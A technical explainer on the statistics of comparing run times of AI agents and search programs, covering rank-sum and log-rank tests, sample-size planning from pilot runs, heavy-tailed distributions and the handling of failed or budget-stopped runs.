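Some software hides this limit by using a normal approximation to calculate the p-value. Suppose each system is run three times and every run of B is faster than every run of A. Then U is 9, and under the null hypothesis its mean is 4.5 and its standard deviation is 2.29. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.0495, just below 5%, although the exact p-value is 0.10. Correcting for U being a whole number raises the approximate value to 0.08. For small samples, the evaluator should use the exact p-value.

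Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, confirmed the limit by simulation. They compared algorithms that learn by trial and error, whose results vary between training runs. With two or three runs of each algorithm, the rank-sum test never found a difference, even when the true means were two standard deviations apart.

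Four runs of each system are enough only if every run of B is faster than every run of A. With exponential run times, B would have to be about 36 times as fast as A for this to happen 80% of the time. Colas and colleagues found that the test detected a gap of two standard deviations 68% of the time with five runs of each system and 98% of the time with ten. At a log-spread of 1, a gap that large means that one system's median run time is 7.4 times the other's. With ten runs of each, the test would detect the twofold difference between A and B just over a quarter of the time.

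### Planning from pilot runs

Before a comparison, an evaluator often has a few pilot runs of one system and some idea of how large a speed-up would matter, but no win probability. Happ and colleagues show how to calculate the number of runs needed from the pilot runs and the speed-up. The evaluator scales the pilot times by the speed-up to create artificial data for the other system, then treats the two lists as the true distributions.

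Take A's five run times from the previous section and suppose the evaluator wants to detect a system that is twice as fast.

1. List the pilot times: 24, 41, 66, 110 and 190 minutes.
2. Halve them to get artificial times for B: 12, 20.5, 33, 55 and 95 minutes.
3. Rank all ten times together. A's average rank is 6.8 and B's is 4.2. Divide the difference by ten, the number of times in the two lists, and add 0.5 to get B's win probability: 2.6/10 + 0.5 = 0.76.
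4. For each of A's times, find the share of B's times that are faster. The shares are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, and their variance, σ₁², is 0.0544.
5. For each of B's times, find the share of A's times that are faster. The shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their variance, σ₂², is also 0.0544.
6. Take the variance of the ten ranks, which is 8.25, and divide it by 10² to get σ² = 0.0825. This describes how much U would vary if the systems were equal.
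7. Insert these values into the formula, which for equal run counts is

n = 2[1.96σ + 0.84√((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)]² / (p − 0.5)².

The result is 17.1, so the evaluator would plan 18 runs of each system. Noether's formula with the same win probability gives 20. Each variance here is calculated by dividing by the number of values, not by one less, because the lists stand for complete distributions.

Happ and colleagues illustrate the method with an epilepsy trial. They had seizure counts for 28 patients on a placebo and wanted to detect a drug that halves the number of seizures. The method gave 24 patients per group and Noether's formula gave 26. When they simulated the trial by drawing from the same data, the power was 80% with 24 patients per group and 84% with 26.

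### Power by simulation

An evaluator can also skip the formulas and simulate the whole comparison. Mollan and colleagues recommend this whenever it is feasible, and for run times it takes only a few lines of code:

1. Choose a run-time distribution for each system. This could be a log-normal with a given median and log-spread, or a list of pilot times for A and the same list rescaled for B.
2. Choose a number of runs, n.
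3. Draw n times at random from each distribution. When drawing from a pilot list, allow the same time to come up more than once.
4. Apply the test that will be used on the real data, and record whether the p-value is 0.05 or less.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 10,000 times. The share of repetitions with a significant result is the power.
6. Increase or decrease n until the power is 80%.

With S repetitions, the standard error of the estimated power is at most 1/√(4S), which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 repetitions and 0.16 percentage points for 100,000.

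A simulation can include anything the evaluator knows about the data. For example, if B sometimes takes a different approach that needs ten times as long, the evaluator can add such runs to B's distribution. The evaluator can just as easily round the times, give the systems unequal spreads or use a different test. To check for false positives, the evaluator can give both systems the same distribution and confirm that the test finds a difference no more than about 5% of the time.

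### Small pilots are unreliable

A small pilot gives a simulation poor inputs, which make its answer unreliable. In the worked example, A's five pilot times happen to have a log-spread of only 0.81, but its true log-spread is 1. As a result, the pilot led to a plan for 18 runs of each system, when the right number is about 37. With five values in each list, the estimated win probability can also change only in steps of at least 0.02, so small changes in the pilot times can considerably change the planned number of runs.

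Estimating the win probability from a pilot of both systems is even riskier. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Formulae for power analyses for one-sample t and sign tests*, a page from a research unit in Cambridge, gives an example with four observations in one group, five in the other and an estimated win probability of 0.25. With that probability, Noether's formula gives 21 observations per group. But with so few observations in the example, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could easily be 0.5, which would mean there is no difference to detect.

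Hamilton and Collings (1991), in *Determining the appropriate sample size for nonparametric tests for location shift*, simulated running a small pilot and using it to plan a larger experiment. They found that the planned sample sizes can be very uncertain, both with Noether's formula and with a method that resamples the pilot data. Noether's formula also tended to give too few observations.

A pilot can even show a gap between identical systems. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same learning algorithm and got a p-value of 0.031 from a t-test. An evaluator who took the observed gap as the true effect would have planned a follow-up study to detect a difference that didn't exist. Evaluators are also more likely to follow up a pilot that shows a large gap, so the gaps they plan around tend to be exaggerated.

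It is safer to use the pilot only to estimate the spread of the run times, and to choose the difference to detect without it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a team would switch from A to B only if B halved the median time, it should plan to detect a ratio of 2, whatever the difference in the pilot.

The estimate of the spread is uncertain too. If ten pilot runs with log-normal run times give a log-spread of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.69 to 1.83. The number of runs needed to detect a small difference is proportional to the square of the log-spread, so it could be anywhere from about half the planned number to more than three times it. With 30 pilot runs, the range narrows to 0.6–1.8 times the planned number. A cautious evaluator would repeat the calculation with a log-spread near the top of the interval.

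Evaluators often can't do as many runs as the formula requires. They can instead use it to calculate the smallest difference that a feasible number of runs could detect. At a log-spread of 1 and with 80% power, 100 runs of each system can detect a ratio of medians of about 1.5, 50 runs a ratio of about 1.8, 20 runs a ratio of about 2.7, and 10 runs a ratio of about 4.

If the differences that matter are smaller than this, Mollan and colleagues suggest that some studies should drop the significance test and focus on estimation. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that look for security holes in computer systems, says that realistic studies will often have too few runs to support strong conclusions from p-values alone, and recommends reporting an effect size with every p-value. For run times, the Hodges-Lehmann ratio with its confidence interval is a good choice.

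## What do heavy-tailed run times do to the number of runs needed?

A run-time distribution has a heavy tail when very long runs are common enough to dominate the mean or make the variance infinite. Extreme runs can't distort a rank-sum test, because the test uses only the order of the run times. But a wide spread makes the two systems' times overlap more, so detecting a given ratio of medians takes more runs. Heavy tails and wide spreads usually occur together, which is probably why people confuse their effects.

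### Log-spread and run count

For log-normal times, the log-spread and the ratio of medians determine the win probability, and Noether's formula converts that into a number of runs of each system:

| Log-spread | 90th percentile ÷ median | Ratio of medians 1.25 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 43 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 85 | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 333 | 103 | 37 | 17 |
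| 1.5 | 6.8 | 745 | 228 | 80 | 33 |
| 2 | 13 | 1,323 | 403 | 140 | 57 |

When B's median run time is half of A's, B is faster in 84% of pairs of runs at a log-spread of 0.5, but in only 60% at a log-spread of 2. The evaluator therefore needs 12 runs of each system at the smaller spread and 140 at the larger.

A few extreme runs increase the number of runs needed by much less than this. Suppose A and B have a log-spread of 1, except that 5% of each system's runs get stuck and take 100 times as long as they otherwise would. A stuck run loses to almost every normal run, and would still do so if it took only 20 times as long. B's win probability falls from 0.69 to 0.67, and the number of runs needed rises from 37 to 45. A t-test on the times in minutes, which compares means, would need about 67 runs of each system without the stuck runs and about 1,500 with them.

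### Pareto times

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that a run lasts longer than t as (m/t)^a, where m is the shortest possible time and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when a is 1 or less.

Suppose both systems have the same tail index and A's times are distributed like k times B's. If k were 1, B would lose half of all pairs. Multiplying A's times by k multiplies the chance that B is still running when A finishes by k^(−a), so

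win probability of B = 1 − ½k^(−a).

If one system's run times are twice as long as the other's, the probability that a run of the slower system takes longer than a run of the faster one is 0.75 when the tail index a is 1 and 0.65 when a is 0.5. Noether's formula then gives 21 and 61 runs of each system, respectively. When a is 0.25, it gives about 207.

An infinite mean is therefore no obstacle in itself. The logarithm of a Pareto time has a standard deviation, or log-spread, of 1/a. Pareto times with a = 1 need 21 runs, while log-normal times with the same log-spread need 37, even though their mean and variance are finite. The difference comes from the short runs. If a = 1 and the median times are 60 minutes for A and 30 for B, no run of A can take less than 30 minutes, so half of B's runs are faster than every run of A. AI agents probably don't have such a sharp minimum time, so the log-normal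 counts are safer for planning.

### Why comparing means fails

A t-test divides the difference between two sample means by its standard error, which normally shrinks with the square root of the number of runs if the variance is finite. With a tail index of 1.5, the variance is infinite and the typical error in estimating the mean shrinks only with the cube root, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs instead of four. With an index of 0.5, the mean is also infinite, and the sample mean tends to grow in proportion to the number of runs.

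Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) give an example of this in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They ran a randomized search program many times on one puzzle and counted its backtracks, or retreats from dead ends. The median quickly settled at one backtrack, but the mean kept jumping as they added runs and never settled.

One very long run can also hide a difference. In the earlier example with five runs of each system, changing A's slowest run from 190 minutes to 190 hours leaves U at 19 but lowers the t statistic from 1.5 to 1.0, even though it makes A's mean run time much longer. The long run adds nearly as much to the standard error as to the difference between the means, so t stays close to 1 however long the run is, well below the 2.3 or so needed for significance.

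In practice, a budget cuts off the tail and makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the budget the evaluator chose.

### The relative efficiency of the tests

Statisticians compare tests by their relative efficiency, the ratio of the run counts that two tests need for the same power against the same small difference. An efficiency of 1.5 against the t-test means that 100 runs do the work of 150. For a shift, in which one group's values are the other's plus a constant, the large-sample formulas are

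rank-sum test against t-test: 12σ²(∫f²)²

median test against t-test: 4σ²f(M)²

where f is the probability density of the values, σ their standard deviation and M their median.

| Shape of the distribution | Rank-sum test against t-test | Median test against t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.333 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 0.637 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cauchy (infinite variance) | unbounded | unbounded |

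Heavy tails increase σ without much changing the density where most values lie, which favors the rank-based tests. For Laplace and Cauchy data, the median test needs three-quarters as many runs as the rank-sum test.

For normal data, the rank-sum test is almost as efficient as the t-test. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) describes the loss as one observation in about 22 for the signed-rank test, a one-sample relative with the same efficiency. Hodges and Lehmann proved that the rank-sum test's efficiency relative to the t-test is never below 0.864 if the variance is finite, a result that *A remark on the ARE between Wilcoxon's and van der Waerden's scores* (2011) describes as a surprise at the time. The rank-sum test therefore needs at most about 16% more runs than the t-test, and Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013) note in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* that its possible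 advantage has no upper limit. They also discuss a rank test that replaces the ranks with values from a normal distribution. The rank-sum test's efficiency relative to that test can't exceed 6/π, or about 1.91.

These figures assume that the two systems' times differ by a constant shift, which for run times is usually realistic only on a log scale. For log-normal times, 0.955 is therefore the rank-sum test's efficiency relative to a t-test on the *log* times. With a twofold difference and a log-spread of 1, that t-test needs about 34 runs of each system, while the rank-sum test needs 36 by the more accurate method of Shieh and colleagues. A t-test on the times in minutes is less efficient. Relative to it, the rank-sum test's efficiency for a small proportional difference is 0.955(e^(s²) − 1)/s², where s is the log-spread. This is 1.1 at a log-spread of 0.5, 1.6 at 1 and 12.8 at 2.

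A t-test on log times is therefore a good choice when the log times roughly follow a bell curve, and it directly gives a confidence interval for the ratio of medians. It loses its advantage when the log times also have heavy tails. In the example with 5% stuck runs, it needs about 66 runs of each system, compared with 45 for the rank-sum test. For Pareto times with a = 1, it needs about 33, compared with 21. Since the rank-sum test needs only about 5% more runs than the t-test even in the t-test's best case, an evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the distribution should normally use the rank-sum test.

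Researchers in reinforcement learning once gave different advice. In their 2019 simulations, Colas and colleagues compared learning algorithms by their scores and recommended Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal spreads. But with 30 runs of each algorithm and a shift of half a standard deviation, the rank-sum test detected the difference between two log-normal distributions 80% of the time and the t-test 53%. For normal distributions, the figures were 46% and 48%. The log-normal result overstates the rank-sum test's advantage for run times, because Colas and colleagues created the difference by adding a constant rather than multiplying by a factor. At a log-spread of 1, the rank-sum test's large-sample efficiency relative to the t-test is 7.4 for a small added constant and 1.6 for a small proportional change.

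They objected to the rank-sum test because of its false positives. When they gave a skewed and a symmetric distribution the same median, the test gave a significant result far more than 5% of the time, and more often as the number of runs grew. But as in Fagerland's simulations, the win probability wasn't 0.5, so the difference was real. When both distributions were log-normal and one had twice the standard deviation, the rank-sum test kept to its 5% false positive rate with more than ten runs, while the t-tests had a rate of about 7%. Two systems' run times are more likely to resemble that case than a skewed distribution paired with a symmetric one.

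### Evidence from search algorithms

The best evidence for very heavy tails comes from older programs that solve combinatorial puzzles. Gomes, Selman and Crato reported such tails in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (1997) and believed they were the first to find them in a purely computational setting. In a fuller study in 2000, Gomes and colleagues examined backtracking programs, which build a solution one choice at a time and go back when they reach a dead end. They made these programs break ties between choices at random, then ran them up to 10,000 times on a single problem.

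On one school timetabling problem, 80% of runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't found one after 1,000,000. Across eight combinations of problem and program, the estimated tail index ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, so the model implies an infinite mean in every case. The search space is finite, but the runs never came close to exhausting it. If the whole distribution followed a Pareto curve, detecting a twofold difference would take about 38 runs of each program with an index of 0.67 and over 1,100 with an index of 0.10.

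Gomes and colleagues attribute the heavy tails to critical variables, a small set whose values largely determine the rest. A run that sets these variables well at the start finishes quickly, but one that makes a bad early choice may search an exponentially large part of the search tree that contains no solution.

*How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* points out that restarting helps because a run that has already taken very long will probably take much longer still. On the timetabling problem, restarting after every 1,000 backtracks gives each attempt an 80% chance of success. A run then takes at most 1,250 backtracks on average, and the chance of needing more than 10,000 is about one in ten million. The tail is no longer heavy, because the chance that a run is still unfinished falls by a constant factor with each attempt. Gomes and colleagues report speed-ups of up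 to a hundredfold with restarts.

Not all search programs have heavy-tailed run times. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems or on some easy ones. They also found none when they gave a logistics problem to a local-search program, which starts from a complete guess and keeps altering it. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) studied a search program guided by neural networks on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Most of the training puzzles had no heavy tail, while the harder ones more often had a heavy *left* tail, an excess of unusually short runs. Restarts don't always help, and in *Counting-Based Search* (2014) they made every tested method worse on a problem called Market Split.

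Later work on local search found milder distributions. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) added redundant logical statements to a problem in 5,000 different ways, solved each version 100 times, and averaged each version's step count. The 5,000 averages closely followed a log-normal distribution. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) preferred the Johnson SB distribution, which has a lower and an upper limit and can come very close to a log-normal. Averaging 100 runs removes most of the variation between single runs, so both papers describe how difficulty varies between versions of a problem. Their results are of little help in estimating the log-spread an evaluator would see when repeating one task.

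Gomes and colleagues don't count log-normal distributions as heavy-tailed, because their variance is finite. Lorenz and Wörz call them long-tailed and prove that every long-tailed distribution has a restart time that lowers the mean run time. For system A, with a median of 60 minutes and a log-spread of 1, the best policy is to restart after about 104 minutes, which lowers the mean from 99 minutes to 88.

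### How much do AI agents' runs vary?

The measurements of agents suggest a smaller spread on a typical task. Bai and colleagues found that, of four runs, the one that used the most tokens used on average twice as many as the one that used the fewest, which corresponds to a log-spread of about 0.35. With that spread, an evaluator comparing two systems on one task would need only about 7 runs of each to detect a twofold difference, 15 for a ratio of 1.5 and 43 for a ratio of 1.25.

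That average covers tasks whose run-to-run variation differs widely. Bai and colleagues found more variation on the tasks that used the most tokens. The largest gap they found between two runs was 30-fold. If both runs came from the same model, the log-spread can't be 0.35 for every task, because the largest gap among 4,000 sets of four runs would then be only about sevenfold. In that case, some tasks must have a much wider spread or a heavier tail than a log-normal, but four runs per task are too few to tell which.

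The more expensive runs also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. This resembles a search program stuck after a bad early choice. Restarts might therefore help agents too, but a restart discards any useful work the agent has done.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks 8 or 16 times each with GPT-5.4 and found wide variation on all four benchmarks. They report that token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold. A tenfold gap between the highest and lowest of 8 to 16 runs would suggest a log-spread of about 0.65 to 0.8. With that spread, detecting a twofold difference between two systems takes 17 to 25 runs of each. Their software stopped any run that reached two hours, 500 model calls or 30 million tokens, so the data don't cover the tail beyond those limits.

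Run times measured in minutes also vary with the speed of the servers. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) found that ten agent frameworks spent between 47% and 78% of their run time waiting for the model. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) measured how long model servers took to begin a response, repeating each condition three times. Under light load, the medians of the three repetitions typically had a log-spread of 0.01 on one server program and 0.08 on the other. Under heavier load, the typical log-spread rose to between 0.2 and 0.25. In the worst case, the three medians were 6.2, 29.3 and 4.8 seconds, a log-spread of 0.97.

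When independent factors multiply a run time, the squares of their log-spreads add. If an agent's log-spread is 0.35 and the server stretches each whole run by a random factor with a log-spread of 0.97, the total is √(0.35² + 0.97²) = 1.03. The number of runs needed for a twofold difference then rises from 7 to about 39 per system. This is an extreme case, because the wait for a response to begin is only part of a run. But it shows why an evaluator who wants to compare minutes should take the log-spread from timed pilot runs, not from token counts.

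The same addition explains why the calculation must exclude the spread across tasks, which doesn't reflect how consistently either system performs a given task. That spread can be large. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used a median of about 22,000 tokens per run on one benchmark and 760,000 on another with the same harness. Chang and colleagues found that even tasks that use the same component of an application can differ 32-fold in how long they take. If an evaluator pools single runs from many tasks, and typical times across those tasks have a log-spread of 1, a within-task log-spread of 0.35 becomes 1.06 in the pooled data. A rank-sum test that ignores which task each run came from would then need about 41 runs of each system to detect a twofold difference, instead of 7.

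### The same median but a different tail

Suppose systems E and F both have log-normal run times with a median of 60 minutes, but E's log-spread is 0.5 and F's is 1.5. The win probability is exactly 0.5, so a rank-sum test has no useful power. However many runs the evaluator added, the test would find a difference only about 7% of the time, which is a slightly inflated false-positive rate. Yet one run in ten takes longer than 114 minutes with E and 410 minutes with F. F also has more very short runs. Its fastest 10% finish within 9 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for E's.

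The evaluator should instead compare whatever matters to the people who will use the systems:

| What to compare | E | F | Runs of each system needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed within two hours | 92% | 68% | 40 |
| 90th percentile | 114 minutes | 410 minutes | 35 |
| Mean | 68 minutes | 185 minutes | 170 |
| Spread of the log times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 |

If there is a deadline, the simplest measure is the share of runs that meet it. The evaluator must choose the deadline beforehand, because the result depends on it. With a 30-minute deadline, 32% of F's runs finish in time, compared with 8% of the other system's.

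The 90th percentile is useful for judging how long a slow run can take, but it is hard to estimate well from small samples. With 28 runs or fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that even the slowest run is below the true 90th percentile. The mean, which matters for total cost, is the hardest of the four to compare because it depends heavily on F's longest runs.

The Brown-Forsythe test compares spreads directly. It replaces each log time with its distance from its system's median log time, then tests whether the average distances differ between the systems. The test takes the fewest runs, but it can show only that one system is less consistent, not that it is worse.

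The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between two run-time distributions, so it can detect differences of any kind. For E and F it would need about 60 to 70 runs of each system. It is also a poor way to study the tails because, as Lorenz and Wörz point out, even a large relative error in the tails produces only a very small gap.

Whether F's long tail matters also depends on whether users can restart it. If they restart any run that hasn't finished after 21 minutes, and the log-normal distribution still fits F's short run times, its mean time to finish falls from 185 minutes to 76, close to E's 68, and its 90th percentile from 410 to about 175. An evaluator whose users would restart slow runs should therefore time F with restarts.

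## What if many runs never succeed?

A run that never succeeds has no run time, but the evaluator must still count it. Leaving out the failures can make the less reliable system look faster. Three methods include them: a rank-sum test that ranks every failure last, the log-rank test, and the mean time up to the budget. Each result holds only for the budget the evaluator chose.

### Comparing only the successful runs

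Suppose system G solves a task quickly or not at all. In ten runs, it succeeds three times, after 5, 8 and 12 minutes, and stops without a solution after 14 minutes in the other seven. System H is slower but more reliable. It succeeds after 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 90 and 120 minutes, and its tenth run is still running at the four-hour budget limit.

Among the successful runs, G's median is 8 minutes and H's is 40. G's run is faster in 26 of the 27 pairs, with an exact p-value of 0.018. An evaluator who dropped the failures would report that G is significantly faster, even though G fails 70% of the time and, from 30 minutes onwards, more of H's runs than G's have succeeded. G's successful runs are fast because G succeeds only by chance, early in a run.

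Dropping failures also distorts the comparison when every run would eventually succeed. With a one-hour budget, the median successful run takes 31 minutes for A and 22 for B. The ratio is 1.4 instead of 2 because more of A's runs exceed the budget and are dropped.

Published data show the same pattern. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday online tasks, such as shopping and booking appointments, once each, with a 30-minute limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest success rate, 3.3%, and the shortest successful runs, typically 313 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%, and its successful runs typically took 698 seconds. Flash Lite solved only five tasks, and those may have been short ones. Timing all the runs is no better than timing only the successful ones. GPT-5.4's median run lasted 196 seconds, a third of Sonnet's, but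 mostly because it stopped early, and it succeeded on 6.5% of the tasks.

A fairer version compares times only on problems that both systems solved. Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, did this for robot planners, some of which used language models. He ran each planner on 50 problems per domain with a limit of 300 seconds, and compared run times only between planners that solved at least 30% of them. He tested success rates separately. But the problems that both planners solve are probably the easier ones, and there may be few of them. If two planners each solve 30% of the problems independently, they will both solve only four or five of the 50 on average. With five pairs, the signed-rank test he used can't reach the 5% level, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%.

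If fewer than half of all runs succeed, the median time to success can't be measured within the budget. If the budget stopped the other runs, we know only that the median is longer than the budget. If they gave up, as G's did, no budget would be long enough. The median of the successful runs alone depends on the success rate. It is roughly the time by which 15% of all runs have succeeded when the success rate is 30%, and 45% when the rate is 90%. An evaluator can instead compare how long the systems take to succeed in the same percentage of their runs, choosing a percentage that both reach. G took 8 minutes to reach 20%, and H took 15.

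### Stopped runs and final failures

A run stopped at the budget might have succeeded later, but a run that gave up or submitted a wrong answer would have failed under any budget. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) makes this distinction by assigning an infinite run time to runs that would never succeed.

Systems differ in how often they run out of time and how often they stop on their own. In ClawBench, GLM-5 reached the time limit on 69 of its 153 runs, while GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its runs itself. Mendez-Mendez found that time-outs and other resource limits caused most failures of the planners that used language models. But with GPT-5 mini, most of the planners that skipped extended reasoning failed mainly by declaring solvable problems unsolvable. More time would help GLM-5 if some of its timed-out runs were on the right track, but it wouldn't help with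 runs that a system ended itself.

Runs can also fail because of the test equipment. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build simulations of living tissue, reran any run that failed because of the sandbox or the model provider, giving the agent an empty workspace and the full budget. It counted time-outs, invalid files and failed simulations as results. Evaluators should write down such a rule before the first run, because they may later be tempted to blame the equipment when a system they favor fails.

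### Ranking failures last

The simplest remedy is to treat every unsuccessful run as tied for slowest and apply the rank-sum test to all the runs. Comparing each of G's runs with each of H's gives 100 pairs. G's 5-minute and 8-minute runs beat all ten of H's, and its 12-minute run beats nine. G's seven failures tie with H's one failure, and each tie counts as half a win. G therefore has 32.5 wins, and H's win probability is 0.675. H now comes out ahead instead of G, though with only ten runs of each the p-value is 0.17.

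Now suppose that one system succeeds in 60% of its runs and another in 30%, and that their successful runs are equally fast. The more reliable system's win probability has three parts:

- It succeeds and the other fails in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and it wins all of them.
- Both succeed in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of pairs, and it wins half of them.
- Both fail in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of pairs, and each tie counts as half a win.

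The total is 0.42 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.65, and Noether's formula gives 58 runs of each system. But ties make U vary less, so if a share f of all runs fails, the variance and the number of runs needed are multiplied by about 1 − f³. Here f is the average of the two failure rates, (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. The factor is therefore 0.83, and the evaluator needs about 49 runs of each system.

Comparing the success rates alone takes only 42 runs. The two systems' successes are equally fast overall, so ranking them by time instead of treating them as tied leaves the win probability at 0.65. But the ranking adds random variation to U, so the test needs about seven more runs.

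The times help when the more reliable system is also faster. If its successful runs take half as long as the other's, with a log-spread of 1, the win probability rises to 0.68 and 33 runs of each system are enough. The times begin to help when the other system's successful runs take about 1.25 times as long. They also help with A and B under a one-hour budget, where A succeeds in 50% of its runs and B in 76%. Comparing these success rates takes 55 runs of each system, but ranking the times with the stopped runs last takes only 41. Ranking takes 37 without a budget, so the budget stops more than a third of the runs but requires only four more of each system. It also reduces the total running time from about 92 hours to 54.

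If the more reliable system is slower, the two differences can cancel out. Suppose the success rates are 90% and 80%, and the first system's successful runs take 28% longer than the second's, again with a log-spread of 1. The win probability is then 0.5, and no number of runs will give the rank-sum test useful power. Medical researchers have the same problem with ventilator-free days, which gives patients who die the lowest score. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* explains that the rank-sum test loses power because a treatment can affect survival and time on the ventilator differently. It describes an alternative that models the two outcomes separately but tests them together. The evaluator should at least report the success rates next to the win probability.

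The evaluator shouldn't discard the ties. In *A note on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test and tied observations*, Neuhäuser and Ruxton (2024) used simulations to test a recommendation to discard ties, and found that an exact test on all the data had more power. Because the failures are tied for last place, discarding ties would also repeat the original mistake of comparing only successes.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

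Ranking failures last works when all the runs have the same budget. If the evaluator stopped one run after an hour and another succeeded after two hours, nobody knows whether the first would have succeeded sooner. Survival analysis can use such data. Medical researchers developed it for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and researchers also use it to compare fuzzers, which are programs that look for software bugs by trying random inputs.

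Take A's five run times from before: 24, 41, 66, 110 and 190 minutes. Suppose the evaluator had needed the machines and stopped the third run at 60 minutes and the fifth at 120. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of runs that are still unfinished at each time:

1. At 24 minutes, five runs are going and one succeeds. Four-fifths remain, so the curve falls from 1 to 0.8.
2. At 41 minutes, four runs are going and one succeeds. Three-quarters of them remain, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
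3. At 60 minutes, the evaluator stops a run. The curve stays where it is, but only two runs are still going.
4. At 110 minutes, one of those two succeeds, and the curve falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

So an estimated 70% of A's runs succeed within 110 minutes. Counting the run stopped at 60 minutes as a failure would give 60%, and dropping it would give 75%.

Peto, Pike and colleagues (1977) explain the multiplication with patients in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*. To live 31 days, a patient must live 30 days and then one more. Each day's survival rate comes from everyone still under observation that day, so a patient who leaves the study on day 20 still contributes to the first 20 rates. If no run is stopped before a shared budget, the curve is one minus the run-time distribution. Peto and colleagues also warn against reading much into a long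 flat stretch at the right-hand end, where few patients usually remain.

### The log-rank test

The log-rank test compares two such curves. Each time a run succeeds, the test asks how likely it was that the success would come from B, given how many runs of each system were still going. Using the same data for A, and B's five times of 9, 18, 33, 52 and 75 minutes:

| Minutes | System that succeeds | A's runs still going | B's runs still going | Expected successes for B |
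|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | B | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 18 | B | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 24 | A | 5 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 33 | B | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 41 | A | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 52 | B | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 75 | B | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 110 | A | 2 | 0 | 0 |

B was expected to have 2.81 of the eight successes and had 5. The variance is the sum, over the eight successes, of A's share of the runs still going times B's share. That sum is 1.66, so the standard deviation is 1.29. B is (5 − 2.81)/1.29 = 1.70 standard deviations above expectation, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. With so few runs, this is only a rough approximation.

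The hazard is the rate at which unfinished runs succeed, and the hazard ratio is one system's hazard divided by the other's. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data*, a tutorial, estimates this ratio by dividing each group's observed number of successes by its expected number, then dividing one result by the other. For B relative to A, this is (5/2.81)/(3/5.19), or about 3. If run times are exponential, the hazard ratio for B relative to A equals A's median run time divided by B's.

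### Successes determine the power

Schoenfeld's formula gives the number of successes that the log-rank test needs, adding both systems together, when each system has the same number of runs:

successes = 4(z₁ + z₂)²/(ln hazard ratio)².

For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes about 65 successes, and detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes 191. The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand runs with a 2% success rate produce only 20 successes, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 3.5.

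To get the number of runs, the evaluator divides by the share expected to succeed. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a heart-failure trial this way: it needs 1,156 deaths or hospitalizations, and 54% of patients are expected to have one, so the trial needs about 2,140 patients. If A's and B's times were exponential, with medians of 60 and 30 minutes, the evaluator would need:

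| Budget | A: success rate | B: success rate | Runs of each system | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 21% | 208 | 64 hours |
| 30 minutes | 29% | 50% | 83 | 65 hours |
| 1 hour | 50% | 75% | 53 | 67 hours |
| 2 hours | 75% | 94% | 39 | 69 hours |
| None | 100% | 100% | 33 | 71 hours |

The total running time hardly changes even though the number of runs changes sixfold. If run times are exponentially distributed, an hour of running yields the same number of successes on average whether it is split into two long runs or six short ones. Real agents can't succeed until they have spent a few minutes reading the task, so a very short budget per run would waste most of the running time.

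### Log-rank or rank-sum?

When the hazard ratio is constant, the rank-sum test has a relative efficiency of 0.75 against the log-rank test for small differences and uncensored runs, so it needs a third more runs. For exponential run times with a twofold difference and no budget, the rank-sum test needs 47 runs of each system and the log-rank test needs 33. The rank-sum test gives more weight to successes that come early, while many runs are still going, whereas the log-rank test weights all successes equally. A budget removes the late successes, so the gap narrows. With a one-hour budget, the rank-sum test needs 59 runs of each system and the log-rank test needs 53.

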